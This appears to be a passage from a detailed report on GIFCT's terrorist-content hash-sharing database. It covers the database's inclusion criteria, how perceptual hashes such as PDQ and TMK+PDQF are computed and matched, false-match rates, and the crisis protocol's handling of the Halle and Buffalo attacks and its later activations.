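Much of the material that qualifies for the database is also evidence of crimes. GIFCT's 2021 definition of its graphic violence label covers the murder, execution, rape or torture of defenceless people, including prisoners and obvious non-combatants. About 350,000 hashes carried this label by the end of 2025. Many of the acts it covers would be war crimes if committed in an armed conflict. Groups like ISIS filmed their own killings for propaganda, and the same films can help investigators identify victims, places and perpetrators.

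The criteria offer some protection. They select material by who produced it, so a witness's film of an atrocity should stay out of the database, and the behavioural tests exclude material from government forces. But once a member has hashed a group's execution video, the hash will match a copy posted by anyone, including a human rights organisation documenting the crime. It will also match a news report that shows a long enough extract.

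Hashing can also make lost evidence harder to recover. After removing a video, a company keeps it for only a limited time, in line with privacy law. It may then have only the hash, which cannot replace the video. If other members have used the hash to remove their copies, an investigator may be unable to find one. GIFCT's labels do not mark material as evidence or journalism, so its figures do not show how often this happens.

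Shared hashes can also spread one company's error. If a video site mistakes a documentary about ISIS for ISIS propaganda and adds its hash to the database, every other member that checks the hash may find the documentary and remove it too. GIFCT lists 23 members that were using the database or connecting to it at the end of 2025, though some belong to the same company.

GIFCT replies that adding a hash "does not prompt any direct or automatic action" on another member's platform. That is true of the database, which cannot delete anything. In GIFCT's example, the other member sends a match to a human reviewer, who checks it against that company's rules.

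However, companies that can ignore a match can also choose to remove every match automatically. They have dropped human review under pressure before, as Google did with its own detection system after Christchurch.

Even when people review matches, they may defer to the label. GIFCT's 2021 interviews give reason to expect this. Most members had small review teams with few linguists, and many lacked expertise in terrorism. Few members required users to give their real names, so a reviewer often could not tell whether a terrorist group's logo came from a supporter or from a professor's lecture slides.

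European law requires a stronger form of this deference. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* says that platforms in the EU must give priority to reports from official "trusted flaggers", such as the Central Bank of Ireland for financial scams. A label in GIFCT's database has no such legal force, but a small company with little expertise has good reason to trust the judgement of Meta or Google over its own.

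A second review should catch obvious errors, such as a hash of a harmless photograph. It is likely to catch fewer mistakes in difficult cases, where the reviewer needs to know the language or the purpose of the post. GIFCT's figures cover only what is in the database, so outsiders cannot tell how many matches members removed automatically or rejected as mistaken. The reply therefore shows that one company's error need not spread to others, but it does not show that this rarely happens.

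### How hashes come out

Members can remove hashes from the database, and GIFCT gives four reasons why they might:

- a company reviews its earlier submissions and finds that some do not fit the criteria;
- another member disagrees with a hash, and the company looks at it again;
- terrorist groups change how they use a piece of content, or new information about it emerges;
- the company no longer holds the original file.

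In 2024, members reviewed their submissions and removed enough hashes to reduce the total slightly, even though the number of distinct items rose by 38,000.

The fourth reason points to a wider problem, because a company that no longer has the original file cannot check whether it was right to submit the hash. Removing the hash is optional, so the database may contain many entries that their contributors cannot verify. Another member can check such a hash only if it finds a matching file on its own service.

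Users have no direct part in this process. GIFCT requires every member to accept appeals, so the maker of the documentary could get it restored on one service. But a successful appeal is not one of the four reasons, and the hash would stay in the database unless the appeal led a member to review it. The documentary could then be matched again on another service. Other members might notice the error and record their disagreement, but by the end of 2025 only about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback.

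### The 2024 review and what followed

In 2024 GIFCT asked outside researchers to examine the criteria again. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led the work. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was to meet about five times between April and October to look for gaps in the criteria and suggest additions. It held sessions with member companies and with experts from six government and civil society organisations. It considered how members used the database and how effective the database and its criteria were.

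These consultations were a good way to learn what members found unclear or difficult, but were less suited to measuring how many hashes were wrong. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare a sample of hashes with the original files, which the companies keep.

The review found that members faced barriers to giving feedback on hashes and to using some of the database's other functions. It also recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. In February, GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out these recommendations during that year.

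The two visible changes since then are modest, and neither altered the kinds of material that qualify. In September 2025 the Perpetrator Content Incident replaced the two older response types that had allowed members to share hashes of attackers' footage. GIFCT first used it on 16 December, after an attacker livestreamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow. By the end of the year, the database held 6,652 hashes from that attack. GIFCT also reported that it could now create hashes itself, which could help small members that lack the staff to do so.

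The written criteria have changed even less. GIFCT's annual report for 2025 still directed readers to the December 2022 version, which names the two retired response types but not their replacement. The report's account of the database also omits which of START's recommendations GIFCT had adopted, an awkward omission after a review meant to improve transparency.

GIFCT planned a new group for 2026, the Signals Community of Practice, to refine the database and work on other information that members could share. Its topics include protocols for sharing web addresses and the analysis of audio. Terrorist groups have long used audio; in 2018, for example, ISIS released a recording purportedly of its leader. But the database did not cover audio at the time of the 2021 review. Audio would be slower to check, because reviewers have to listen to a recording and often need specialist knowledge to recognise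 what they hear.

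## Making and matching the fingerprints

Once a GIFCT member decides that a file meets the inclusion criteria, its software computes one or more hashes of the file and adds them to the database. The number of copies other members find depends on the kind of hash and on how similar they require a match to be. Members that accept looser matches find more altered copies but also flag more harmless files.

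### Exact and approximate matches

A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. According to GIFCT, the database supports two common versions, MD5 and SHA-256. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical. Changing a single bit of a file (one 0 or 1) produces a completely different hash, so comparing two different hashes doesn't show whether the files differ by one pixel or have nothing in common.

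Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's technology director, explained in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* why the database uses several kinds of hash together. Cryptographic hashes are quick to compute and look up, and nearly every match is correct (high precision), but they find few of the copies in circulation (low recall). A service that compresses videos on upload creates a new file each time, so exact matching can miss a copy even if the person who posted it changed nothing.

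Software computes a perceptual hash from the picture a viewer would see, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Companies compare two hashes by measuring how far apart they are. This has lower precision but higher recall than accepting only identical hashes.

Perceptual hashing compares pictures rather than the objects in them. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives the example that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

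### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

In August 2019, five months after the Christchurch attack, Facebook released two hashing programs, PDQ for images and another for video. Davis and Rosen (2019) announced them in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, and wrote that Facebook already used both on terrorist propaganda and shared the resulting hashes through GIFCT. Anyone may use or inspect the code, whereas Microsoft's older program, PhotoDNA, requires a licence.

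PDQ works in four steps:

1. It shrinks the image, converts it to shades of grey and smooths it into a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation that describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad, such as a light top and a dark bottom, and others are as fine as hair or grain. PDQ keeps 256 numbers, which give the strengths of broad patterns.
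3. It finds the median of those numbers, the value that half of them exceed.
4. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which produces a hash of 256 bits.

Compression mostly alters fine detail, which PDQ discards, so most of the bits in the hash stay the same. The program also gives each image a quality score. A low score means that the image is nearly featureless, like a blank screen, so its hash is more likely to match unrelated images.

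Software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which their bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance. PDQ's developers recommend treating two images as a match if this distance is no more than 30 or 31 bits, depending on the version of their guidance.

An example with invented numbers, and with eight bits instead of 256, shows the method at work:

| Image | Pattern strengths | Median | Hash | Distance from original |
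|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 45, 30, 7, 52, 21, 38, 16 | 25.5 | 01101010 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 13, 44, 26, 8, 50, 27, 37, 15 | 26.5 | 01001110 | 2 |
| Unrelated image | 40, 33, 9, 14, 5, 48, 29, 20 | 24.5 | 11000110 | 4 |

Compression slightly changed every number in the copy, but only two bits flipped, because the third number fell just below the median and the sixth rose just above it. With a threshold of two bits, the copy matches the original and the unrelated image does not.

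Eight bits would be far too few in practice. Of the 70 eight-bit strings with four 1s and four 0s, 17 differ from the original by at most two bits. If all 70 were equally common, about one unrelated image in four would match by chance.

The longer hash almost removes this danger. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr with 50 random others. Across these 50 million pairs, the average PDQ distance was 128 bits, half the hash's length, as if someone had tossed a coin for each bit. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the distances spread around the average, was about 8 bits. A threshold of 31 is therefore almost 12 standard deviations below the average, and coin tosses would practically never produce a match.

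Even so, the closest pair in the study differed by only 10 bits. McKeown and Buchanan had removed exact duplicates but not near-copies, so the pair may have been one photograph saved twice. False matches come mainly from pictures that resemble one another, such as posters made from the same template, so the odds of a chance match are a poor guide to how often they happen. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), near-copies in a product catalogue accounted for most of the false matches.

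Approximate matching also takes more computing than looking up an exact string, but an index can reduce the work. Suppose software divides every 256-bit hash into 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 places, at least one pair of corresponding pieces differs in at most one place, because two differences in every piece would make 32. The software can therefore look up the pieces first and compare whole hashes only when a pair of pieces is that close.

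### How well altered images match

Researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested PDQ soon after its release (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019). They took 225,887 images from ten investigations into child abuse material, altered each one in several ways and measured the distance between the fingerprints of the copy and the original. After conversion to another file format, 99.96 per cent of the copies stayed within 30 bits of the original. Most copies with a line of added text stayed within 20 bits. But when the researchers placed a large, opaque police logo in one corner, just over half of the copies fell outside the threshold.

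McKeown and Buchanan made similar comparisons with 250,000 of their Flickr photographs. The table converts their results for PDQ into bits.

| Change to the image | Average distance from original | Copies with an identical hash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy compression | 2.4 bits | 23% |
| Enlargement by half | 6.1 bits | 1.6% |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18.5 bits | 0.006% |
| Small logo, text and web address | 26.3 bits | 0.002% |

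All four averages are within the recommended threshold, but few of the copies had the same hash as the original. A company that accepted only identical PDQ hashes would have missed about three-quarters of the compressed copies, although they looked much like the originals. Some copies were also far outside the threshold, including a compressed one that was 114 bits from its original, almost as far as an unrelated picture. Changes to an image's layout had much larger effects, with average distances well beyond the threshold.

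Matching is probably harder during an attack than it was in either study. Neither study used terrorist material, and each test applied only one change to a clean original. A copy that has passed through several services may have been compressed, resized and captioned in turn.

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran a harder test in October 2026. They applied 79 kinds of change to images, audio and video, and compared 21 image-matching methods, including newer ones that rely on machine learning. They set the acceptable rate of false matches in advance, at one in ten million comparisons. The best method found 75.5 per cent of the altered images, so even recent software misses many altered copies when its users insist on few false matches.

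### Video and documents

Hashing every frame of a video and comparing them all would take a great deal of storage and computing. Facebook's video program, TMK+PDQF, instead summarises the whole sequence of frames. It converts the video to 15 frames per second and calculates 256 pattern strengths for each frame, as PDQ does for an image, but doesn't reduce them to bits. It then averages them over the whole video and adds a set of weighted averages that record how the picture changes over time.

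The full result takes up 258 kilobytes, about 8,000 times as much as a PDQ hash. The simple average takes up only one kilobyte of this, so the software compares it first. If two videos score at least 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, the software compares their weighted averages on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score of at least 0.7 counts as a match. Most unrelated videos fail the first comparison, so the software can skip the second.

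Dalins and colleagues tried this on 3,366 videos. Every copy still matched after they changed its format, reduced its data rate or halved its dimensions. As with images, matching became much less reliable when they altered what appeared on the screen.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, released another method, vPDQ, in 2022. It computes PDQ hashes for individual frames and measures how many of them two videos share. For example, if software takes 60 frames from a one-minute clip and 54 closely match frames in a known attack video, the clip shares 90 per cent of its frames with that video. The method suits short extracts, which an average over a whole video may not represent well.

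GIFCT hashes the text inside PDFs using a technique called TLSH. Similar texts produce similar hashes, so a manifesto can match even if someone has changed its layout or a few words. A translated version needs its own hash.

### From one company's decision to another's

Suppose a moderator at company A, a video site, reviews a propaganda video and removes it under A's rules. The moderator then separately judges whether the video meets GIFCT's inclusion criteria. If it does, A's software computes an MD5 hash and a TMK+PDQF hash and sends both to the database, with labels for the type of file, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows.

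The next day, someone uploads a smaller version to company B, a file-sharing service. B's software computes the same two kinds of hash. The MD5 hashes differ because the file has changed, but the TMK+PDQF scores are 0.93 and 0.88, well above 0.7. In the process GIFCT describes, B's software sends the file to a human reviewer.

The reviewer can watch B's copy and read A's labels but cannot see A's original, so they have to judge both whether the copy matches the labels and whether it breaks B's rules. B might delete a copy that a supporter shared publicly and leave one that a researcher stored in a private folder. Both copies would have the same match score, because the score measures only how similar the videos are.

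Perceptual hashes preserve some of the structure of a picture, so they reveal more about the original file than cryptographic hashes, which reveal almost nothing. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research in which recognisable images were reconstructed from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes, and Thorley acknowledged in 2023 that AI systems might be able to reverse some hashing methods. A leak of the database could therefore expose recognisable images, including those of victims. GIFCT gives access to the database only to its own staff and to members that have signed an information-sharing agreement.

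### Small error rates and large numbers

A platform compares each upload with many hashes, and each comparison could produce a mistake. Suppose a group of platforms receives a billion harmless images and checks each against 300,000 hashes, slightly fewer than the number of distinct images in the database. That is 300 trillion comparisons. Suppose users also upload 10,000 copies of known terrorist images, and the software finds 9,000 of them.

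| False-match rate per comparison | Harmless images matched | Share of all matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 30,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | about 30 | 99.7% |

The software finds the same 9,000 copies in every row. Even at one error in ten billion comparisons, more than three-quarters of its matches (30,000) are false, because real copies are so rare among the uploads. Reviewing those false matches at one minute each would take 500 hours. A company that removed every match automatically would avoid that work but would also remove 30,000 harmless images.

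Some hashes would cause more false matches than others, although this calculation treats them all alike. Most might cause none, while the hash of one popular poster template might cause thousands. A member that noticed this could report that hash or stop matching against it, which would help more than making every comparison stricter.

A company can also reduce false matches by lowering the threshold, but it will then miss more altered copies. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of how governments could misuse software that scans images on people's phones, set a PDQ threshold equivalent to about 83 bits. At that setting, 1 per cent of harmless images matched, which would mean 10 million false matches among a billion uploads.

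The best threshold depends on what a company does after a match. A company that sends matches to trained reviewers can accept a looser threshold than one that blocks uploads automatically. Members make these choices themselves, so two companies can check the same upload against the same database and get different results.

### Why one item has several hashes

The database held about 5.6 hashes per distinct item at the end of 2024 (2.3 million divided by 408,000) and about 5.9 a year later.

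One reason is that members use different hashing programs. A company cannot compare a PDQ hash with a PhotoDNA hash, even if both come from the same image. Ofcom points out that there is no known way to convert one into the other without the original file. A contributor that wants many members to recognise an item therefore has to hash it in several ways.

Altered copies add more hashes. Each time someone saves a video in a new format, the new file has its own cryptographic hash, even if a viewer would notice no difference. A heavily edited copy may also need a new perceptual hash. GIFCT's annual reports do not break down the total by hashing method, so the average does not show which reason matters more.

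The same problem affects the figures for Christchurch. For 2024, GIFCT published percentages instead of a count. About 13 per cent of hashes had an incident label, and 30.68 per cent of those came from the Christchurch attack:

2.3 million × 0.13 × 0.3068 ≈ 92,000

Because GIFCT had rounded the first two numbers, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 86,000 to 97,000. The exact count for the end of 2025, 90,772, falls within that range, so the small difference from 92,000 is not evidence that members removed Christchurch hashes during the year.

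Neither figure is a count of distinct videos. Members shared hashes of just over 800 visually distinct videos in the first three days after the attack. If all 90,772 hashes came from those videos, each video would have more than 110 on average. More likely, members also added hashes of later variants, still images and many files that look the same but have different cryptographic hashes.

Comparisons between databases can also confuse hashes with items. In 2022, Ofcom listed more than 5 million hashes in a database of child sexual abuse material run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and at least 320,000 in GIFCT's. But GIFCT counted about 370,000 distinct items the following March, so the 320,000 was probably a count of items, each with several hashes. Tech Against Terrorism also says that terrorist-content databases are comparatively small, partly because such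 content has to be judged in context, which makes it harder to verify.

### What matching cannot find

A hash only helps a company find copies of something that somebody has already found. AI image generators make this limitation worse, because they can produce new pictures as easily as a person can copy old ones. If someone uses AI to retouch a known propaganda poster, PDQ may still match it if the broad pattern of light and dark survives. But if the person generates a hundred posters with the same slogan and different scenes, a member has to find and hash each one separately.

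Machine-learning systems that represent what an image shows could recognise more of these variants, but Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that they may also match different photographs of the same object. A system used to detect terrorist content could therefore match a propaganda picture to a reporter's photograph of the same scene.

European law requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, which gives platforms another signal. The mark shows that AI made the material but not whether it promotes terrorism, and it does not help with output from systems that leave no mark.

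New footage of an attack presents the same difficulty even when no AI is involved. If two accomplices film from different positions, a hash of one recording will not match the other. Live video is harder still, because people can watch it before anyone has decided what it is. Software can compare the frames of a live broadcast with known material as they arrive, and Facebook designed its programs to work in real time. This can catch someone who rebroadcasts an old attack video, but not the first broadcast of a new attack, because the database contains nothing that matches it.

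Computing the hash causes little of the delay in responding to an attack. On a laptop, Dalins and colleagues needed about one-fortieth of a video's running time to hash it, which would be around 25 seconds for the 17-minute Christchurch broadcast. A company needs much longer to learn that an attack is under way, find the attacker's video and warn the other companies.

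## Responding while an attack video spreads

GIFCT's members developed the Content Incident Protocol, a crisis procedure meant to shorten that delay, over the months after the Christchurch attack. It later became the highest level of a wider set of procedures, the Incident Response Framework.

### From the first alert to the debrief

GIFCT first has to learn that an attack has happened. Its *Incident Response* (2022), a debrief on an attack in Buffalo, New York, describes GIFCT as a small organisation with limited capacity. GIFCT relied on online alert tools, its members, governments and police for early warning.

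When GIFCT hears of an attack, it contacts its members, even if nobody has found any footage. By June 2022 it had done this for more than 270 terrorist or mass violence events in 41 countries, and had activated the Content Incident Protocol for three of them.

Activation depended on four conditions, which GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets out:

1. a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event has taken place;
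2. a perpetrator or accomplice has livestreamed or recorded video of it;
3. the video shows murder or attempted murder;
4. the video is on a member's platform, or is spreading so widely that it seems certain to get there.

The first condition included mass violence, so nobody had to establish the attacker's motive in the first few hours. GIFCT's operating board then made the formal decision. In 2022 only the four founding companies sat on the board, so they decided for every member.

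Members could add hashes of this kind of video to the hash-sharing database only after activation. Until then, a company could remove copies from its own service and warn the others.

GIFCT also notified governments, which had no vote. After the Buffalo attack it alerted the US government and its own advisory committee. By the time of a 2023 attack in Louisville, Kentucky, it was also notifying the people who ran the separate crisis protocols of the European Union and the Christchurch Call, according to GIFCT (2023). Any EU member state, or the police agency Europol, can activate the EU protocol. By October 2022 they had used it once, after the murder of the French teacher Samuel Paty.

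GIFCT closed the protocol when members confirmed they were seeing noticeably less of the material, but they could still add hashes afterwards. It then held a debrief to look for improvements.

The members also rehearsed their response. In September 2019, companies, European police and governments worked through a six-part scenario at Europol's headquarters in The Hague. They held another exercise in Wellington that December. GIFCT ran another exercise on 10 May 2022, four days before the Buffalo attack.

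### The first activation, at Halle

On 9 October 2019, about a month after the exercise in The Hague, a gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in Halle, Germany. He broadcast the attack on Twitch for 35 minutes. Twitch said that five people watched live and about 2,200 more saw an automatically saved recording (Washington Times, 2019). It initially said it had taken 30 minutes to remove the recording, but that figure is not reliable, because Tech Against Terrorism (2019) repeated it and then amended it in January 2020.

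According to GIFCT's own timeline (2019), the founding companies first contacted one another at about 2 p.m. German time. Witnesses had said that the attacker wore a camera, but GIFCT did not confirm that a video existed until about 6:15 p.m., when copies were circulating on services outside the forum. The board activated the protocol at 7:09 p.m. and closed it about 22 hours later.

The activation came more than five hours after the first contact, although VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response* described it as immediate. The board's decision took at most 54 minutes of that time. For the rest of it, the companies did not know whether there was a video to act on. GIFCT promised afterwards to streamline its decisions.

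During the activation, members shared hashes of 36 visually distinct videos, compared with more than 800 in the three days after Christchurch. GIFCT called the Halle material "significantly less impactful". The protocol may partly explain the smaller number, but fewer people may also have wanted to copy and edit the video.

### Buffalo, hour by hour

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people and wounded three at a supermarket in a predominantly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo. He had seen footage of the Christchurch attack on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copied much of that attacker's manifesto. He also planned his broadcast of the attack. According to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), he noted in his diary that viewers needed an account to watch on Facebook but not on Twitch.

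| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 14 May, about 30 minutes before the attack | The attacker sends out invitations to his private server on the chat service Discord, and 15 people accept |
| Shortly before the attack | He starts a broadcast on Twitch, which lasts just under 25 minutes and mostly shows him driving |
| About two hours before activation | He starts shooting, and Twitch cuts off the broadcast within two minutes |
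| 4:52 p.m. | GIFCT activates the Content Incident Protocol |
| 6:04 p.m. | GIFCT announces the activation publicly |
| Sunday 15 May, morning | Facebook users can still post links to a copy on Streamable, a small video site |
| Sunday afternoon | Streamable removes the copy |
| 6:31 p.m. | GIFCT closes the protocol |
| Thursday 19 May | Tech Against Terrorism has by now found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms |

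Based on Ofcom's estimate of "approximately 2 hours", the first shots were fired at around 2:30 to 3 p.m. The broadcast was removed two minutes after the first shots, though some accounts mistakenly give two minutes as the length of the whole broadcast.

Twitch was far quicker than Facebook had been after Christchurch, and at most 28 people watched the broadcast, but a copy still got out. Ofcom thought a viewer had probably recorded the broadcast, though nobody had proved this, and Twitch told the regulator that no one had used its own tools to make the copy. Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), a reprinted Washington Post report, identified the watermark of a screen-recording program on the Streamable copy. A faster decision by GIFCT's board could not have prevented that recording.

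A faster decision could have helped members block later copies of the video. GIFCT was already in touch with members before 4:52 p.m., and each could search its own service, but for about two hours they could not pool their hashes of the video. Long clips had appeared widely within hours of the shooting.

In the little over 25 hours between activation and closure, members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items (740 images and 130 videos). GIFCT defines such an item as a cluster of files that a person would see as identical or almost identical. It acknowledged that the total did not measure how many people had seen the material, but thought it reflected significant attempts to evade detection. Some variants may have had more innocent origins, as some did after Christchurch.

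### Copies outside the forum

The copy of the attack video on Streamable, which did not belong to GIFCT in 2022, drew more than 3 million views. Most viewers came through links on much larger sites. One link on Facebook was shared 46,000 times and stayed up for more than ten hours. Some people who reported the link posted screenshots of Facebook's reply that the link did not break its rules, though Meta later said it did.

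Facebook would probably have blocked uploads of the video itself, but Meta told Ofcom that users had mainly spread links to copies on other companies' sites. GIFCT had announced a year earlier that it would add hashes of web addresses and PDF manifestos, but it conceded that neither was ready when the attack happened.

Fortune (2022) reported that Meta, under its own procedure, designated the shooting a terrorist attack on the Saturday, which started an internal search for copies of the video and links to it. The ten-hour delay was therefore partly Meta's own failure and not only a result of Streamable's absence from the forum.

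Streamable's terms banned videos promoting terrorism or violence. When The Washington Post emailed a warning early on Sunday, the company sent an automatic reply saying that its staff worked from Monday to Friday. Automatic matching would have worked at the weekend, but only if Streamable had checked its uploads against GIFCT's database and blocked matches without review. Streamable joined GIFCT in 2024. Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* reported copies on Vimeo, another video site, which also joined that year.

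Tech Against Terrorism could reach some services that GIFCT could not. It alerts companies hosting terrorist material without requiring membership, but companies can ignore its alerts.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published a 49-page investigation in October 2022. Michigan Public's *Online platforms radicalized the Buffalo mass shooting suspect, a new report says* (2022) listed the services on which her office examined graphic footage or parts of the attacker's writings. They included Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which GIFCT membership covered, as well as TikTok and Rumble. According to BuzzFeed News, the investigation found that Meta had automatically detected and removed about a million items. James and the state's governor said even two minutes of live violence was "still too much" and called for new laws.

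### What the protocol can take credit for

The scale of the response differed greatly between attacks, even though all three in the table met the same four conditions.

| | Halle, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 | Louisville, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from activation to closure | 22 hours 8 minutes | 25 hours 39 minutes | 15 hours 58 minutes |
| Distinct videos hashed in that time | 36 | about 130 | 1 |

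Ofcom similarly compared Buffalo with a series of shootings in Memphis, Tennessee, that followed four months later. The Memphis gunman broadcast part of his attack on Facebook Live, and GIFCT activated the same protocol, but his footage spread much less than the Buffalo footage. Ofcom inferred that industry responses had "played very little role in determining spread", and that promotion by a small, dedicated group of followers could make a significant difference.

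Two attacks are too few to support such a general conclusion, and the Buffalo video might have spread even further without the protocol. But the comparison is a good reason not to credit the protocol for the small number of Halle videos, because the Memphis footage also spread less than Buffalo's under the same procedure.

### Where the four conditions fell short

The original conditions described an attack like Christchurch. If an attacker published a photograph or audio recording instead of a video, the second condition was not met, however widely the material spread. In 2021 GIFCT therefore added two lower levels of response.

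The first, the Content Incident, covered other material from perpetrators that showed violence from the attack, such as photographs, audio or text. Members could share hashes of it. The second, the Incident, covered attacks with bystander footage or material of uncertain origin, and attacks that drew international media attention. Members received information about these but did not share hashes.

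GIFCT recorded 20 activations from 2021 to 2024, and 12 of them were at the lowest level, Incident. The original protocol would not have applied to most of the cases that GIFCT thought serious enough for a formal response.

The levels were also a poor guide to the amount of material online. The killing in Udaipur, India, has produced more hashes than any other attack in the database, yet GIFCT classed it as a Content Incident, the middle level. GIFCT gave Louisville the highest level, but it produced about three hashes during the activation. GIFCT used the middle level only twice, for Udaipur and for a hostage-taking in Volgograd, Russia. It had written that level for photographs, audio and text, but in both cases the attackers had released videos.

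The Memphis attack met the conditions for activating the protocol, but observers doubted that the gunman had an ideological motive. After the debrief, GIFCT questioned whether members should hash footage from an attack with no identified extremist ideology (GIFCT, 2022). It later activated the protocol for the shootings at the Louisville bank and the high school in Perry, Iowa.

Footage from bystanders is harder to deal with because there are good reasons both to limit it and to leave it up. *After the Attack*, by Reed, Craanen and Bradley, describes how extremists with opposing aims reuse it. ISIS printed a still from a security camera in its newsletter after the 2020 attack in Vienna. Far-right groups circulated livestream footage of a 2024 knife attack in Mannheim, Germany, to support calls for deporting Muslims and immigrants. Such images can also distress victims' families. After militants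 killed seven aid workers and their guide at Kouré, Niger, in 2020, an organisation representing victims of terrorism filed a legal complaint to try to get pictures of the dead removed.

But the same kind of footage can be news. Meta removed bystander footage of the 2024 attack in Moscow that showed visible victims, and its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal. The board noted that people in Russia rely on social media for information during crises. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies apply their existing rules on graphic content, hate speech and glorification of terrorism, with clearer procedures. A shared hash would suit this approach badly because it identifies the footage, not why someone posted it.

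The old conditions also didn't cover what an attacker had done online beforehand. The Buffalo gunman kept a 673-page diary on Discord, which received no reports about it before the attack. GIFCT had grounds to activate because he also broadcast the shooting. An attacker who left a similar diary but filmed nothing would not have met the conditions for sharing hashes, even if other companies could have used the diary to find related accounts on their own services.

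### The three types since September 2025

GIFCT reviewed the whole framework with outside researchers in 2024. Participants worried about AI-generated material appearing around attacks, according to GIFCT, and about violence by people who had radicalised themselves. In September 2025 GIFCT retired all three levels and replaced them with three types:

- **Perpetrator Content Incident:** an attacker or accomplice has produced material directly related to the attack. Members can share hashes of it.
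- **Digital Footprint Incident:** the attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack. Members can share information about how the attacker used their services.
- **Incident Advisory:** the facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end. GIFCT can change the response to another type when it learns more.

GIFCT calls these types "non-hierarchical", so it no longer has to rank an attack's severity before it knows how much material exists. The Perpetrator Content Incident also removes the awkward boundary between videos and other material. Bystander footage still has no type of its own. An Incident Advisory can warn members about this footage but does not make it eligible for the shared database.

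Digital Footprint Incidents carry a different risk for users. Companies use hashes to find copies of a file, but they could use information about an attacker's accounts to find people who had been in contact with him, most of whom may have known nothing about the attack. In its launch announcement, GIFCT promised "information sharing and cross-platform support" for these cases without specifying what members may exchange.

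### How often GIFCT has responded

The table combines the list in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* with two 2024 activations, for Mumbai and Aleppo, that appear only in that year's annual report. It leaves out Christchurch, which GIFCT lists as a prototype.

| Year | Content Incident Protocol | Content Incident | Incident | Perpetrator Content Incident | Digital Footprint Incident | Incident Advisory | Total |
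|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | – | – | 7 |
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 3 | – | – | – | 7 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 2026, to 10 November | – | – | – | 10 | 7 | 11 | 28 |

The entries up to the end of 2024 add up to 22, but GIFCT gives a total of 21. GIFCT counts 11 Incidents, while its two lists together name 12. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) confirms the 14 activations for 2025.

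Activations doubled in 2025 and had doubled again by November 2026. This may be because there were more attacks, or because GIFCT widened its criteria or became more willing to act.

Given the timing, the new framework was probably the main reason for the first increase. In both 2024 and 2025, GIFCT activated its response six times from January to August. From September to December, it did so once in 2024 and eight times in 2025, recording all eight under the new types. A sudden increase in attacks could have coincided with the change, but there had been no similar increase in the previous eight months.

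Wider criteria explain only part of that jump. Six of the eight activations were Incident Advisories, and many of those would probably have qualified before, because the old Incident level already covered any attack that attracted international media attention. It seems more likely that GIFCT had started issuing formal alerts more readily. It had contacted members about more than 270 events in roughly three years, with few activations, so even a small change in its threshold could multiply the number of activations.

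The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. The seven Digital Footprint Incidents belong to a category introduced in September 2025, but without them the total would still be 21, three times the number for 2024. Responses that allowed members to share hashes fell from four in 2024 to two in 2025, then rose to ten in 2026. The new definition is somewhat looser, because it does not require the attacker's material to show violence, but six of the ten fell between 14 September and 21 October 2026, a year after the definition changed. GIFCT had announced no more in its *News & Updates* by early December. The cluster may reflect a real run of attacks in which the perpetrators produced material, but with such small numbers it could also be chance.

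The locations also changed, with attacks in the United States accounting for eight of the 14 activations in 2025 but only two of the 28 in 2026. The other 26 concerned attacks in 17 countries, including Niger, Croatia and the Philippines. Attacks themselves are unlikely to have shifted so sharply in a single year, so GIFCT has probably become better at noticing attacks outside the United States, or more willing to respond to them. It recruited incident response specialists in 2024. Seven platforms joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Snap, which increased the number of member services where an attacker's material might turn up.

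A real increase in attacks may also have contributed, but how much cannot be determined from the number of activations alone. GIFCT would have to publish how many events it reviewed each year and why it did or did not activate a response. Its annual report for 2024 gives only "scores of others" as the number of events it monitored without a formal activation.

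## Paying for the forum and governing it

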